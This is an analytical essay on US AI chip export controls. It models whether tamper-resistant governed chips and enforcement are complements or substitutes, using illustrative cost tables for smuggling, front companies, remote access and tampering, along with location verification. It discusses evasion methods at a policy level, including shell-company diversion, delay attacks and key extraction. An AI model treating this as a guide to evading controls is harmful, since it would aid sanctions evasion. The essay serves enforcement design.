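# Tamper-resistant AI chips and export-control enforcement: how each affects the value of the other

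## AI chip controls and the ways around them

The United States restricts the sale of its most powerful artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China and a group of other countries. AI chips are processors specialised for training and running AI models, and the largest developers use hundreds of thousands of them. Some excluded buyers get the computing power anyway. To stop them, a government can have chips built with tamper-resistant features that check where a chip is or who is using it. It can also police ways around the rules, such as smuggling, buying through front companies and renting chips abroad. Where should the government spend an extra million dollars?

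The answer depends on whether tamper-resistant chips and export-control enforcement are complements or substitutes. They are complements if strengthening one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable.

### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules, investigates violations and decides on applications for export licences, each of which permits a particular sale. When BIS reviews an application under a "presumption of denial", it starts from a refusal, while under "case-by-case" review an applicant who meets the conditions has a real chance of approval. In *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the law firm Miller & Chevalier reports a $44 million increase in enforcement funding for fiscal year 2026 and a request for a further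 $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team.

Chips are easier to control than the data and algorithms that also go into AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one owner can hold. The supply chain is also concentrated in a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, that design the chips, make them and build the manufacturing equipment.

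BIS issued the first broad rules in October 2022. They covered advanced chips, the equipment and technology for making them, and supercomputers, where the destination or final use was China, according to *U.S. Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) by the law firm K&L Gates. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in the BIS announcement that the update would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions". *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the additions included licence requirements for some consumer graphics chips and for exports to dozens more countries that officials suspected of passing chips on to China.

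The controls cover more than exports from the United States. As CNAS explains, they apply to any AI chip above certain performance levels if it contains American components or its maker used American tools or software. They cover sales from one foreign country to another. They also depend on where the buyer is headquartered, so a Chinese company needs a licence for chips it wants to install in, say, Malaysia.

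The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted the world into three tiers with different licence requirements. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, which it never enforced. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that this announcement was not a final action, and the rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

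### What a governed chip is

A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in features that check or limit who uses it, where and for what. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a design based on a security module, a small protected component on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its software is valid and up to date and its operating licence, if the rules require one, is current.

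All of this depends on each chip having a secure identity. The chip signs messages with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine.

Attestation is a signed report of the chip's state, such as which firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) it has loaded. In the procedure O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip generates a pair of keys, and the public key goes to the verifier in advance. The chip then measures what the verifier wants to know and signs the result, and the verifier checks the signature. The verifier learns only that the report came from something holding that chip's key. If an owner could read the key and load it onto another device, that device could answer in the chip's place. The same weakness affects location verification, which estimates where a chip is from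 how long its signed reply takes to reach known servers.

An operating licence is a digital permit that the chip itself reads, separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller. O'Gara and colleagues compare it to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the work done. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the operator obtains a new permit from the issuer, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator. The issuer signs each permit so that the chip can reject forgeries. Each permit also names one chip, so that it will not work on others, and has a higher serial number than the last, so that nobody can reuse an old one. Intel already sells a similar service, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock extra functions on its processors.

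Attestation and location verification can reveal that a chip is missing, but that information is of little use unless someone acts on it. An operating licence has a response built in, because the issuer can decline to renew it, and the chip then stops being useful wherever it is.

How well any of these features hold up against an owner who wants to defeat them depends on tamper resistance, meaning how much money, skill and time it takes to defeat a chip's built-in protections. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker has the means to beat it, and "tamper-resistant" if beating it is too expensive for some attackers but not all. Chip designers have mostly worked to protect users from outsiders, but here the user may be the attacker, with physical access to the hardware and no need to hurry.

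Tamper evidence means that an attack on a chip leaves traces an inspector can find later, but it does not prevent the attack. CNAS regards it as a promising and fairly feasible step towards full tamper-proofing, and as possibly sufficient where inspectors can visit the hardware from time to time. CNAS also distinguishes covert attackers, who will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, from open ones, who do not care who finds out. Traces on a chip can deter a data-centre operator in Singapore who expects an audit, but they can hardly deter an operator in a country that admits no American inspectors. Tamper evidence is therefore useful only if there is an enforcement budget to pay for inspections.

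### The routes

A route is one complete way for a restricted buyer to get AI computing power that the rules deny it. Four routes matter here, the last of which is a lawful alternative to evasion.

A buyer can defeat a governed chip's protections so that the chip runs without a valid operating licence or reports false information about itself. The word "complete" in the definition matters here because the buyer must first obtain the chip. Unless the seller had permission to deliver it, the buyer pays for both diversion and tampering.

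Diversion means sending lawfully exported chips on to a buyer or place the rules forbid, and smuggling is diversion across a border. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors before shipping them to China. Exporters check their customers against the Entity List, the BIS roster of organisations subject to special restrictions, but a new shell company is not on it. According to CNAS, setting up a shell company typically costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while uncovering and listing one can take years.

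Remote access lets a buyer use chips in someone else's data centre over a network, often in a third country to which the export was lawful. Customs inspections can't detect this because no chips are shipped to the buyer. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) said that cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to reach advanced American computing power from places where the chips may not go.

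Companies in China can lawfully buy whatever chips US rules still allow, and those rules have changed over time. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. The change was mainly meant to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August some H200s went to the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland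 China. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Lawful purchase matters to enforcement because a company that can buy a decent chip legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for a better one, but for now very few chips are available this way.

### How a buyer compares them

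The route cost is what a route adds to the normal price of computing power, including the expected cost of being caught. In an invented example, a chip normally costs $30,000, a chain of middlemen charges $36,000 for it, and officials seize one shipment in ten after the buyer has paid. The buyer then spends an average of $40,000 for every chip that arrives, so the route cost is $10,000 per chip, of which $6,000 goes to the middlemen and $4,000 comes from the risk of seizure. Better policing raises both parts, because officials seize more shipments and middlemen charge more when they face prison.

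Delay also makes chips less useful to the buyer, because AI chips age quickly. O'Gara and colleagues assume a useful life of around three years. If newer chips make them obsolete on that schedule, a buyer who waits six months for chips to pass through a chain of front companies can lose about a sixth of their useful life.

Scale is harder to price. The same paper gives more than 100,000 chips as typical for frontier AI developers. The Malaysian shipment, at 2,400 chips, was about a fortieth of that. A method that works well for 2,400 chips may not work forty times over, because each repetition gives investigators another invoice, shell company and witness. A university laboratory that wants a few hundred chips may therefore rank the same routes quite differently from a company that wants to train a frontier model.

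The routes also differ in risks other than seizure. A company that rents computing power can lose it overnight if the provider cuts the connection, but it has not spent money on hardware. A smuggled chip without governance features keeps working once installed. A governed chip whose protections the buyer has defeated carries an intermediate risk, because a later software update or inspection might expose the tampering.

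The least a restricted buyer must pay for chips is the cost of the cheapest route still open. This floor depends on how many chips the buyer wants, and may be low for the first thousand but much higher for a hundred thousand.

### Why tampering is still mostly a future route

CNAS wrote in December 2024 that no widely deployed technical solution could stop an unauthorised user from running an AI chip after export. Without such protection, the user does not need to tamper with the chip. Commercial chips do have some of the necessary features, such as secure start-up and attestation, but CNAS notes that their makers did not typically design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware, verifying chip location and enforcing limits on use among the field's unsolved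 technical problems.

US law does not yet require any of this. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would oblige exporters to secure advanced chips against diversion. The industry's trade association called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". Periodic on-site audits would count as one, so the bill could take full effect without making any chip harder to tamper with. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales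 to China* (2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

Meanwhile, manufacturers keep adding to the stock of chips without such features, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the longer development takes, the larger this harder-to-govern pool will grow. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work to achieve adequate hardware security. If every chip sold after that had these features, and chips lasted three years, the last of the old stock would leave service roughly four and a half to seven years after the work began. Firmware updates could add a simple operating licence to some exported chips much sooner, and CNAS suggests them for shipments to places with a high risk of diversion. But an update cannot change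 the hardware, so it would add very little tamper resistance.

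## The argument that the cheapest route sets the value of hardening

Suppose chipmakers solved these problems next year, and breaking a new chip's protections cost more than buying the chip. A Chinese company that rents computing power abroad through a front company would keep renting, because it doesn't need to tamper with a chip.

How much a government gains by hardening chips (making them more tamper-resistant) therefore depends on what buyers would otherwise do. If buyers already have a cheaper route than tampering, the government gains nothing.

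### The argument as a formula

Number the routes from 1 to n. The government spends xᵢ on obstructing route i, and the resulting route cost is cᵢ(xᵢ) per chip, which goes up as spending goes up. A buyer who knows all the costs picks the lowest, so:

floor = min{c₁(x₁), c₂(x₂), …, cₙ(xₙ)}

The government can raise a buyer's minimum cost only by making the cheapest route more expensive, because the buyer wasn't going to use a costlier one. Once the cheapest route costs as much as the next cheapest, the government has to raise the cost of both, and when they catch up with a third, all three. Raising the minimum therefore gets more expensive as it rises, because the government has to pay for each increase on more routes.

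A buyer who would pay at most v above a chip's normal price will give up if even the cheapest evasion route adds more than v. Giving up can therefore be treated as another route, with a cost of v that policing cannot change.

The formula simplifies by assuming that every route can supply as many chips as the buyer wants, that spending on one route has no effect on the others, and that the government cares only about how much evasion costs.

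### What analysts compare tampering with

Several analysts have come close to this argument, but none of those discussed here compares the cost of tampering with the cost of every other route. Rohlf (2024) probably comes closest, arguing in an essay on governed chips that unless every chip under export control has a governance mechanism there is "no protection at all", because an adversary will choose "the shortest path to the compute they require".

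"No protection at all" is too strong. If unprotected chips are scarce and expensive, a buyer may find it cheaper to tamper with a governed one. Hardening then raises the buyer's lowest possible cost, up to the price of an unprotected chip. Rohlf is right whenever an unprotected chip costs less than a governed chip plus the tampering, which is plausible while most chips in service are unprotected.

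Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, applies similar reasoning to two ways of renting chips. In May 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent American chips in a third country or in the United States. Tan expected that restricting only the foreign rentals would push Chinese companies towards American data centres, and so favoured closing both routes at once.

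Tan also quotes Mike Lawler, the congressman behind a bill to control remote access, who called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* gives that label to a licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let each firm in a middle-tier country import up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, every year without a licence. Unless they cost exactly the same, cloud rentals and the licence exception can't both be the weakest link for the same buyer at the same time. Without prices for the alternatives, calling either one the weakest link means little more than calling it weak.

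Engineers who design governed chips tend to use a different test. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a chip secure enough if, for most actors, bypassing its protections costs more than it is worth. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, wants tampering to cost companies and well-funded private groups more than compliance does, and tampering by states to leave evidence. Both tests compare tampering with compliance and leave out the other routes, so in the formula they compare only one cᵢ with v.

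Applying Petrie and Aarne's test to export controls could lead a government to overspend. Suppose an unlocked chip is worth $20,000 to the buyer on top of its price, tampering costs $8,000 and renting costs $5,000. By their test, the protection is too weak and the government should raise the cost of tampering above $20,000. However much it spent doing so, the buyer would still rent for $5,000. The test makes more sense for treaties and domestic rules, which are Petrie and Aarne's main interest, because there the chip's owner often has it lawfully and the question is whether the owner will cheat.

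### Hirshleifer and Varian

The minimum in the formula comes from the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that for some of these goods a community gets only the smallest of its members' contributions, not the sum that economists had usually assumed. If each person looks after one link of a chain, for example, the chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In a short correction to the paper, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the contribution of person i and X is what the community gets.

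Hirshleifer wanted to know how far people would leave the work to others. In theory, they should do so least under the weakest-link rule, since nobody else can make up for a neglected link. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results matched it.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer systems, whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. It compares the weakest-link case to a city wall of uneven height, where the defence is only as good as the lowest point. Each person weighs the benefit of a working system against their own effort. Nobody gains by doing more than the least motivated person, so that person's effort determines the reliability of the whole system. When the work is harder for some people than for others, adding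 people makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work barely worthwhile.

In chip controls, as in Hirshleifer's and Varian's models, the weakest point determines the strength of the whole defence. But those models have many contributors, each paying for part of one defence, while here one government defends many routes from a single budget, so the findings about shirking do not carry over directly. Varian's paper also has a short section on adversaries, but its attacker faces only one defence. With chip controls, the cheapest route sets the minimum because the buyer can choose among routes.

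Varian's calculation for a single planner is a closer match. Suppose one person's effort costs c₁ per unit and another's costs c₂. If efforts add up, the planner can get all of it from whoever is cheaper. If only the weakest link counts, the planner needs effort from both, and each extra unit of strength costs c₁ + c₂. Varian shows that the planner then chooses a less reliable system than when efforts add up. The same calculation applies to a government that has to make two routes harder together.

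A government should aim to equalise the buyer's cost across routes, at least among those it spends money on. Varian's planner wants equal effort on every link, but equal spending would be a mistake for a government because a dollar spent on checking cloud customers may raise that route's cost far more than a dollar spent on chip design raises the cost of tampering.

Assuming one government with one budget is also a simplification. Chipmakers harden chips, cloud companies check their customers, and Malaysia polices companies in Malaysia. To the extent that these parties act separately, Varian's incentive problem applies again. A chipmaker that pays for its own security work has little reason to make tampering cost $14,000 when the same buyer can get access through a careless cloud provider for $5,000.

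### An example with three routes

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of real prices. All are route costs in thousands of dollars per chip.

- **Tampering (A):** the buyer gets a governed chip through a front company, which costs 2, and then defeats its protection, which costs 6. The total is 8.
- **Smuggling (B):** the buyer smuggles in a chip that has no protection, which costs 10.
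- **Remote access (C):** the buyer rents chips abroad through a front company, which costs 5.

An unprotected chip costs more to get hold of than a governed one because governments may well restrict exports of governed chips less. Burga proposed a yearly limit of 200 H100-equivalents for a firm in a country with a high risk of diversion, and the full 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. A buyer who wanted 10,000 chips in a year would have needed 50 front companies to get uncertified chips, but only six to get certified ones.

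Now suppose the government can double the chip's protection from 6 to 12, police remote access until it costs 15, or do both.

| Policy | Tampering (A) | Smuggling (B) | Remote access (C) | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 10 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Double the protection | 14 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Police remote access | 8 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Both | 14 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Doubling the tamper protection alone doesn't raise the cost of the buyer's cheapest route, because the buyer was renting anyway. Policing remote access alone raises that cost by 3, at which point tampering becomes the cheapest route. Doing both raises it by 5. The two measures are complements, because each adds 2 more when the other is in place.

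This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Doubling the protection raises the cost of tampering from 8 to 14, but only the part of that increase below the cost of the cheapest alternative helps. While remote access costs 5, none of it helps. Once remote access costs 15, the cheapest alternative is smuggling at 10, so the part from 8 to 10 helps. Making an alternative more expensive can increase the useful part but never reduce it. As long as the routes are separate, measures against different routes are never substitutes, and at worst neither affects the value of the other.

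Evaluators can therefore test hardening fairly only if they state what other enforcement is in place. An auditor who evaluated the programme while remote access still cost 5 would find no benefit and might recommend cancelling it, even though it would be worth $2,000 per chip once the government policed rentals.

Even in the combined policy, most of the extra protection is wasted. Protection worth 8 would have raised the cost of tampering to 10, level with smuggling, so the last 4 adds nothing. Raising the cost of remote access past 10 adds nothing either. A government that knew these numbers would stop at 10 on both and then decide whether it could afford to raise the cost of all three routes together.

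### Inside a single route

The tampering route has two steps because, as *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) points out, a buyer who has smuggled a chip with an operating licence must still deceive the regulator into renewing the licence or defeat the licensing mechanism.

Suppose the government has already raised the cost of remote access to 15 through policing, so tampering is the cheapest route at 8 and smuggling is next at 10. If investigators raise the cost of the front from 2 to 4, the cost of tampering and the floor both rise to 10. Raising the chip's protection from 6 to 8 has the same effect. If the government does both, tampering costs 12, but buyers switch to smuggling and the floor stays at 10. Each measure is worth 2 alone and the two together are also worth 2, so policing fronts and hardening chips are substitutes here.

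The two measures are substitutes only because smuggling, the next-cheapest route, limits the benefit of making tampering more expensive. If smuggling cost 20, the two costs would still be added together, but each measure would add its 2 regardless of the other, for a total of 4.

Barriers also look like substitutes when described by the buyer's chance of getting past them, because the better one barrier is, the less the other adds. Let q₁ be the chance of getting a governed chip through a front company, and q₂ the chance of then defeating the chip's protection. If the two are independent, the chance of doing both is q₁ × q₂. With q₁ at 0.8 and q₂ at 0.5, 40 attempts in 100 succeed, and chips hardened enough to halve q₂ would stop 20 of them. If better policing had already halved q₁ to 0.4, only 20 attempts in 100 would succeed without the hardening, and the same hardening would stop 10.

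That result assumes a fixed number of attempts. A buyer who can keep trying cares about how many attempts it takes on average to get one working chip, which is 1/(q₁ × q₂). Halving q₂ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises that number from 2.5 to 5 when q₁ is 0.8, and from 5 to 10 when q₁ is 0.4. By this measure, hardening adds more when enforcement is better, and the two are complements until some other route becomes cheaper. Which measure fits depends largely on whether the buyer can try again after a failure. A refused order is a small setback when shell companies are cheap, but a seized shipment of 2,000 chips or a prison sentence may end the operation.

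The hardware's function also matters. CNAS expects that full tamper-proofing would reduce the need for physical inspections. Location verification would instead make investigators more useful. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says it would help officials spot smuggling and decide where to send investigators. According to the report, a software version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Burga notes that even a chip that stops responding is useful, because BIS then knows where to look.

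Enforcement can also make the hardware more useful. The IAPS report recommends a central registry of who owns each chip and where it should be. According to the report, this would make it much harder to fake locations on a large scale. The claim that hardening and enforcement are substitutes within a route is therefore weaker than the claim that they are complements across routes. The substitutes claim fits features that block use better than features that report on it.

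Buyers use fronts on more than one route, so making fronts more expensive can raise the cost of several routes at once. If investigators add 2 to the cost of every front in the original example, tampering rises from 8 to 10 and remote access from 5 to 7. Smuggling also rises, from 10 to 12, if smugglers use fronts. The cheapest route then costs 7 instead of 5, with no change to any chip. Hardening can't do this because it affects only the tampering route.

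### One-off costs and the size of the buyer

So far, defeating a chip's protection has cost a flat $6,000. In practice, a team may have to spend heavily on studying the design and finding a weakness before it unlocks its first chip. Call this one-off cost F, and let m be the cost of applying the break to each chip. A buyer who unlocks N chips then pays, for each one:

F/N + m

Let F be $50 million and m be $1,000, which are again illustrative figures. For 10,000 chips, the cost per chip is $5,000 + $1,000, or the $6,000 in the earlier example. Other buyers face very different costs. The table gives costs in thousands of dollars per chip, and the total for tampering includes $2,000 per chip for the front.

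| Chips wanted | F/N | Tampering in total | Remote access | Cheaper of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 103 | 5 | Remote access |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 | 5 | Remote access |
| 25,000 | 2 | 5 | 5 | Equal |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5 | Tampering |

A university laboratory that wants 500 chips would never pay to develop its own way of breaking the chip's protections, while a company that wants 100,000 would find tampering cheaper than renting. Hardening the chip a little more would not affect the laboratory but would immediately raise the company's costs. Unfortunately, the company can also absorb a one-off cost more easily.

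In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) designs protection to withstand a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that aims to unlock more than 10,000 chips. If the whole budget were a one-off cost, it would be $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips and $10,000 per chip for 100,000. Buyers might also share a break, or someone might sell it as a service, in which case N, the number of chips sharing the cost, would be the number in the whole market. Epoch AI, a research group, has added up allegations, largely unproven in court, of diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Spread over 300,000 chips, $1 billion is about $3,300 each.

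Designers can respond by raising F, raising m or reducing N. To bring tampering up to 5 for the company that wants 100,000 chips, they would have to quadruple F to $200 million or raise m from $1,000 to $2,500. Raising m has the advantage of adding the same cost per chip however many chips a buyer wants. Rohlf similarly contrasts a software flaw present in every chip, which is cheap to exploit, with a design that forces the attacker to extract a different key from each one. Burga's draft rule would require that removing the security features take time or money in proportion to the number of chips.

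Physical attacks already have a high m. Petrie and Aarne note that their usefulness at scale depends on the equipment available, the time and cost per chip, and how often the modification works. Failures alone can be expensive: if one chip in ten is destroyed and each cost $30,000, the losses add about $3,300 to the cost of every chip that survives. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, because it would spread through an entire production run. Such a backdoor would have a large F and an m close to zero.

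Petrie's own design is meant to raise m as far as possible. It would scatter thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs in order to work. An attacker usually needs only one weak point, but here would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The cost of the attack would therefore be the total for all those blocks, not the cost of the cheapest one. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a percent of an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leaves little room once designers add defences against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

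But the attacker can still look for a way around defeating the blocks one by one. If all the blocks share a design flaw, an attacker who finds it can defeat them all, which is why Petrie suggests mixing several designs on the same chip. Anyone who stole the keys that sign the licences could approve as many chips as they liked. The cheapest-route argument therefore applies inside the chip as well. Adding blocks helps only while attacking them one by one is cheaper than finding a shared flaw or stealing a key.

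Chipmakers could raise F by varying their designs, because an attacker who defeats one design can then attack only a fraction of all chips, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. If there were four equally common designs and each cost $50 million to break, the company that wants 100,000 chips would need $200 million to unlock a random assortment. That would raise tampering to 5, level with remote access. Varying the designs would not work if the company could choose which chips its fronts ordered, since it would order 100,000 of the design it had already broken.

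Software updates reduce N, because the security module that CNAS proposes would force users to install the fix for any known flaw. If a break worked only until the next update, attackers would have to recover its cost from the chips they unlocked before then. Rohlf doubts that patching would go so smoothly on chips held by an adversary.

### When the government doesn't know the costs

Officials don't know what each route costs, and costs differ between buyers. Both facts weaken the argument without refuting it. If the costs are uncertain, a small increase in the cost of one route raises the expected minimum cost by that increase multiplied by the probability that the route is the cheapest.

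Suppose officials put the probability of being the cheapest route at 70 percent for remote access, 20 percent for smuggling and 10 percent for tampering. Making tampering $100 more expensive then raises the expected cost of the cheapest route by about $10, compared with about $70 for remote access. With many buyers, the same calculation works if the percentages are shares of the chips they want. Hardening therefore keeps some of its value. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) studies public goods of this less strict kind, which economists call "weaker-link" goods, and treats Hirshleifer's strict minimum as the extreme case.

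Tamper resistance and enforcement remain complements. If the government makes remote access much more expensive, some of its 70 percent chance of being the cheapest route shifts to tampering, so each extra $100 of tamper resistance raises the expected cost of the cheapest route by more than $10.

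## The case for building security into chips first

The calculation that makes enforcement look like the better investment assumes that hardened chips only prevent tampering, and it leaves out the time needed to deploy them. Some chip features also help investigators catch smugglers, which raises the cost of a route that buyers already use. Hardened chips take years to develop and years more to replace the old ones, so a government that starts only once tampering is the cheapest route will be too late.

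The case covers two different projects, though. One is location-reporting software that a manufacturer can send to chips already in use. The other is hardware that resists tampering by the chip's owner. The software is cheap and nearly ready and the hardware is neither, so evidence about one often doesn't apply well to the other.

### How a server can tell where a chip is

Location verification relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a quick reply can only have come from nearby. The check has three steps:

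1. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and how long the reply took.

The number is random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal had at most t/2 milliseconds to travel each way, so:

distance ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100t km

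A chip that replies after 1 ms must therefore be within 100 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 25 ms to reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, however good its connection.

The formula gives the chip's maximum distance, not its position. Busy networks, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to sign all slow the reply, so a chip 10 km away may look 300 km away. The reverse can't happen unless something closer answers with the chip's key. This suits export controls, because officials mainly need to know that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to China. An owner who deliberately slows the replies only makes the chip look farther away, and so more suspicious. Officials lose some of this protection if they estimate a position by combining several delays, because the owner can shift the estimate by slowing some replies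 more than others. IAPS discusses such "delay attacks" and ways to counter them.

Published accuracy figures for location verification range from 20 to 60 miles. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supports tracking, gives a median of about 60 miles. The Center for AI Safety, which also supports tracking, says about 50. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). These figures don't necessarily conflict, since CSET's is a best case. A signal travels 20 miles (32 km) and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a slight network delay prevents that accuracy.

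FAI considers a median error of 60 miles (about 97 km) precise enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That is convincing for Malaysia but less so for Vietnam, because half of all estimates are off by more than that and Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. IAPS's case study was Japan and China, which are easier to tell apart than China and Vietnam because hundreds of kilometres of sea separate them.

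Location verification looks fairly simple to set up. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, and fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the technology already has commercial uses and has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips.

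Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia passes every location check, because the chips are where they should be. In the earlier example with three routes, where renting was cheapest at 5, location verification would not have raised the floor. It would have helped in the last row of that table, where the government had already dealt with renting and tampering, and smuggling at 10 was the cheapest route left.

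The check also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an attacker with physical access may be able to extract it. Instead of a stored key, they propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint, which is based on measurable quirks of that chip. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

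### What a silent chip is worth to an investigator

Unless a smuggler forges a chip's replies, the chip will answer too slowly or not at all. Either way, investigators learn that something may be wrong and which company last had the chip.

Suppose a region has 100,000 registered chips, and smugglers have sent 2,000 of them on to China. Repairs and network faults also cause 5 percent of the other 98,000 to miss their checks in a given month. Investigators then have 6,900 suspicious chips, of which 2,000, or 29 percent, have really gone. If they have time to look into 500 chips a month, the number of diverted chips they find depends on how they choose them:

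| How investigators choose 500 chips | Diverted chips found |
|---|---|
| At random | 10 |
| From chips that fail the check, if half the diverted chips send forged replies | 85 |
| From chips that fail the check, if none do | 145 |

Location verification makes each investigation more than 14 times as productive here, but it finds nothing if nobody investigates. The two measures are complements, even though both act on the same smuggling route. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines whether technical controls in chips can substitute for institutional enforcement. Location verification, at least, can't replace that enforcement.

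Tamper resistance also helps find smuggled chips, a benefit that the cheapest-route argument left out. In the example, preventing forged replies raises the number of chips found from 85 to 145, even though nobody is trying to unlock a chip. A smuggler who wants to stay hidden has to defeat the chip's protection as well as get past customs, which adds the cost of tampering to a route that didn't previously require it.

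Built-in security also speeds up detection. Investigators can take years to uncover a shell company, but a server that checks on chips daily can flag a missing one the next day. Investigators probably won't recover the chip from Shenzhen, but they can stop the next shipment to the same buyer and question the middlemen while the evidence is recent.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the service is free and open source and lets operators see where their chips are, monitor their condition and verify their integrity cryptographically. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* notes that the tracking is in software and quotes Nvidia's assurance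 that its chips have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

Nvidia has since moved towards requiring some cloud companies to use the tool. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud providers in the region had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

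Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times as many as the tool now covers. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chip models or say what would happen to an operator that refused. It also says the signed reports behind the tool work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Since researchers have demonstrated location verification on the older H100, Nvidia could perhaps extend the tool to more of the chips already in use.

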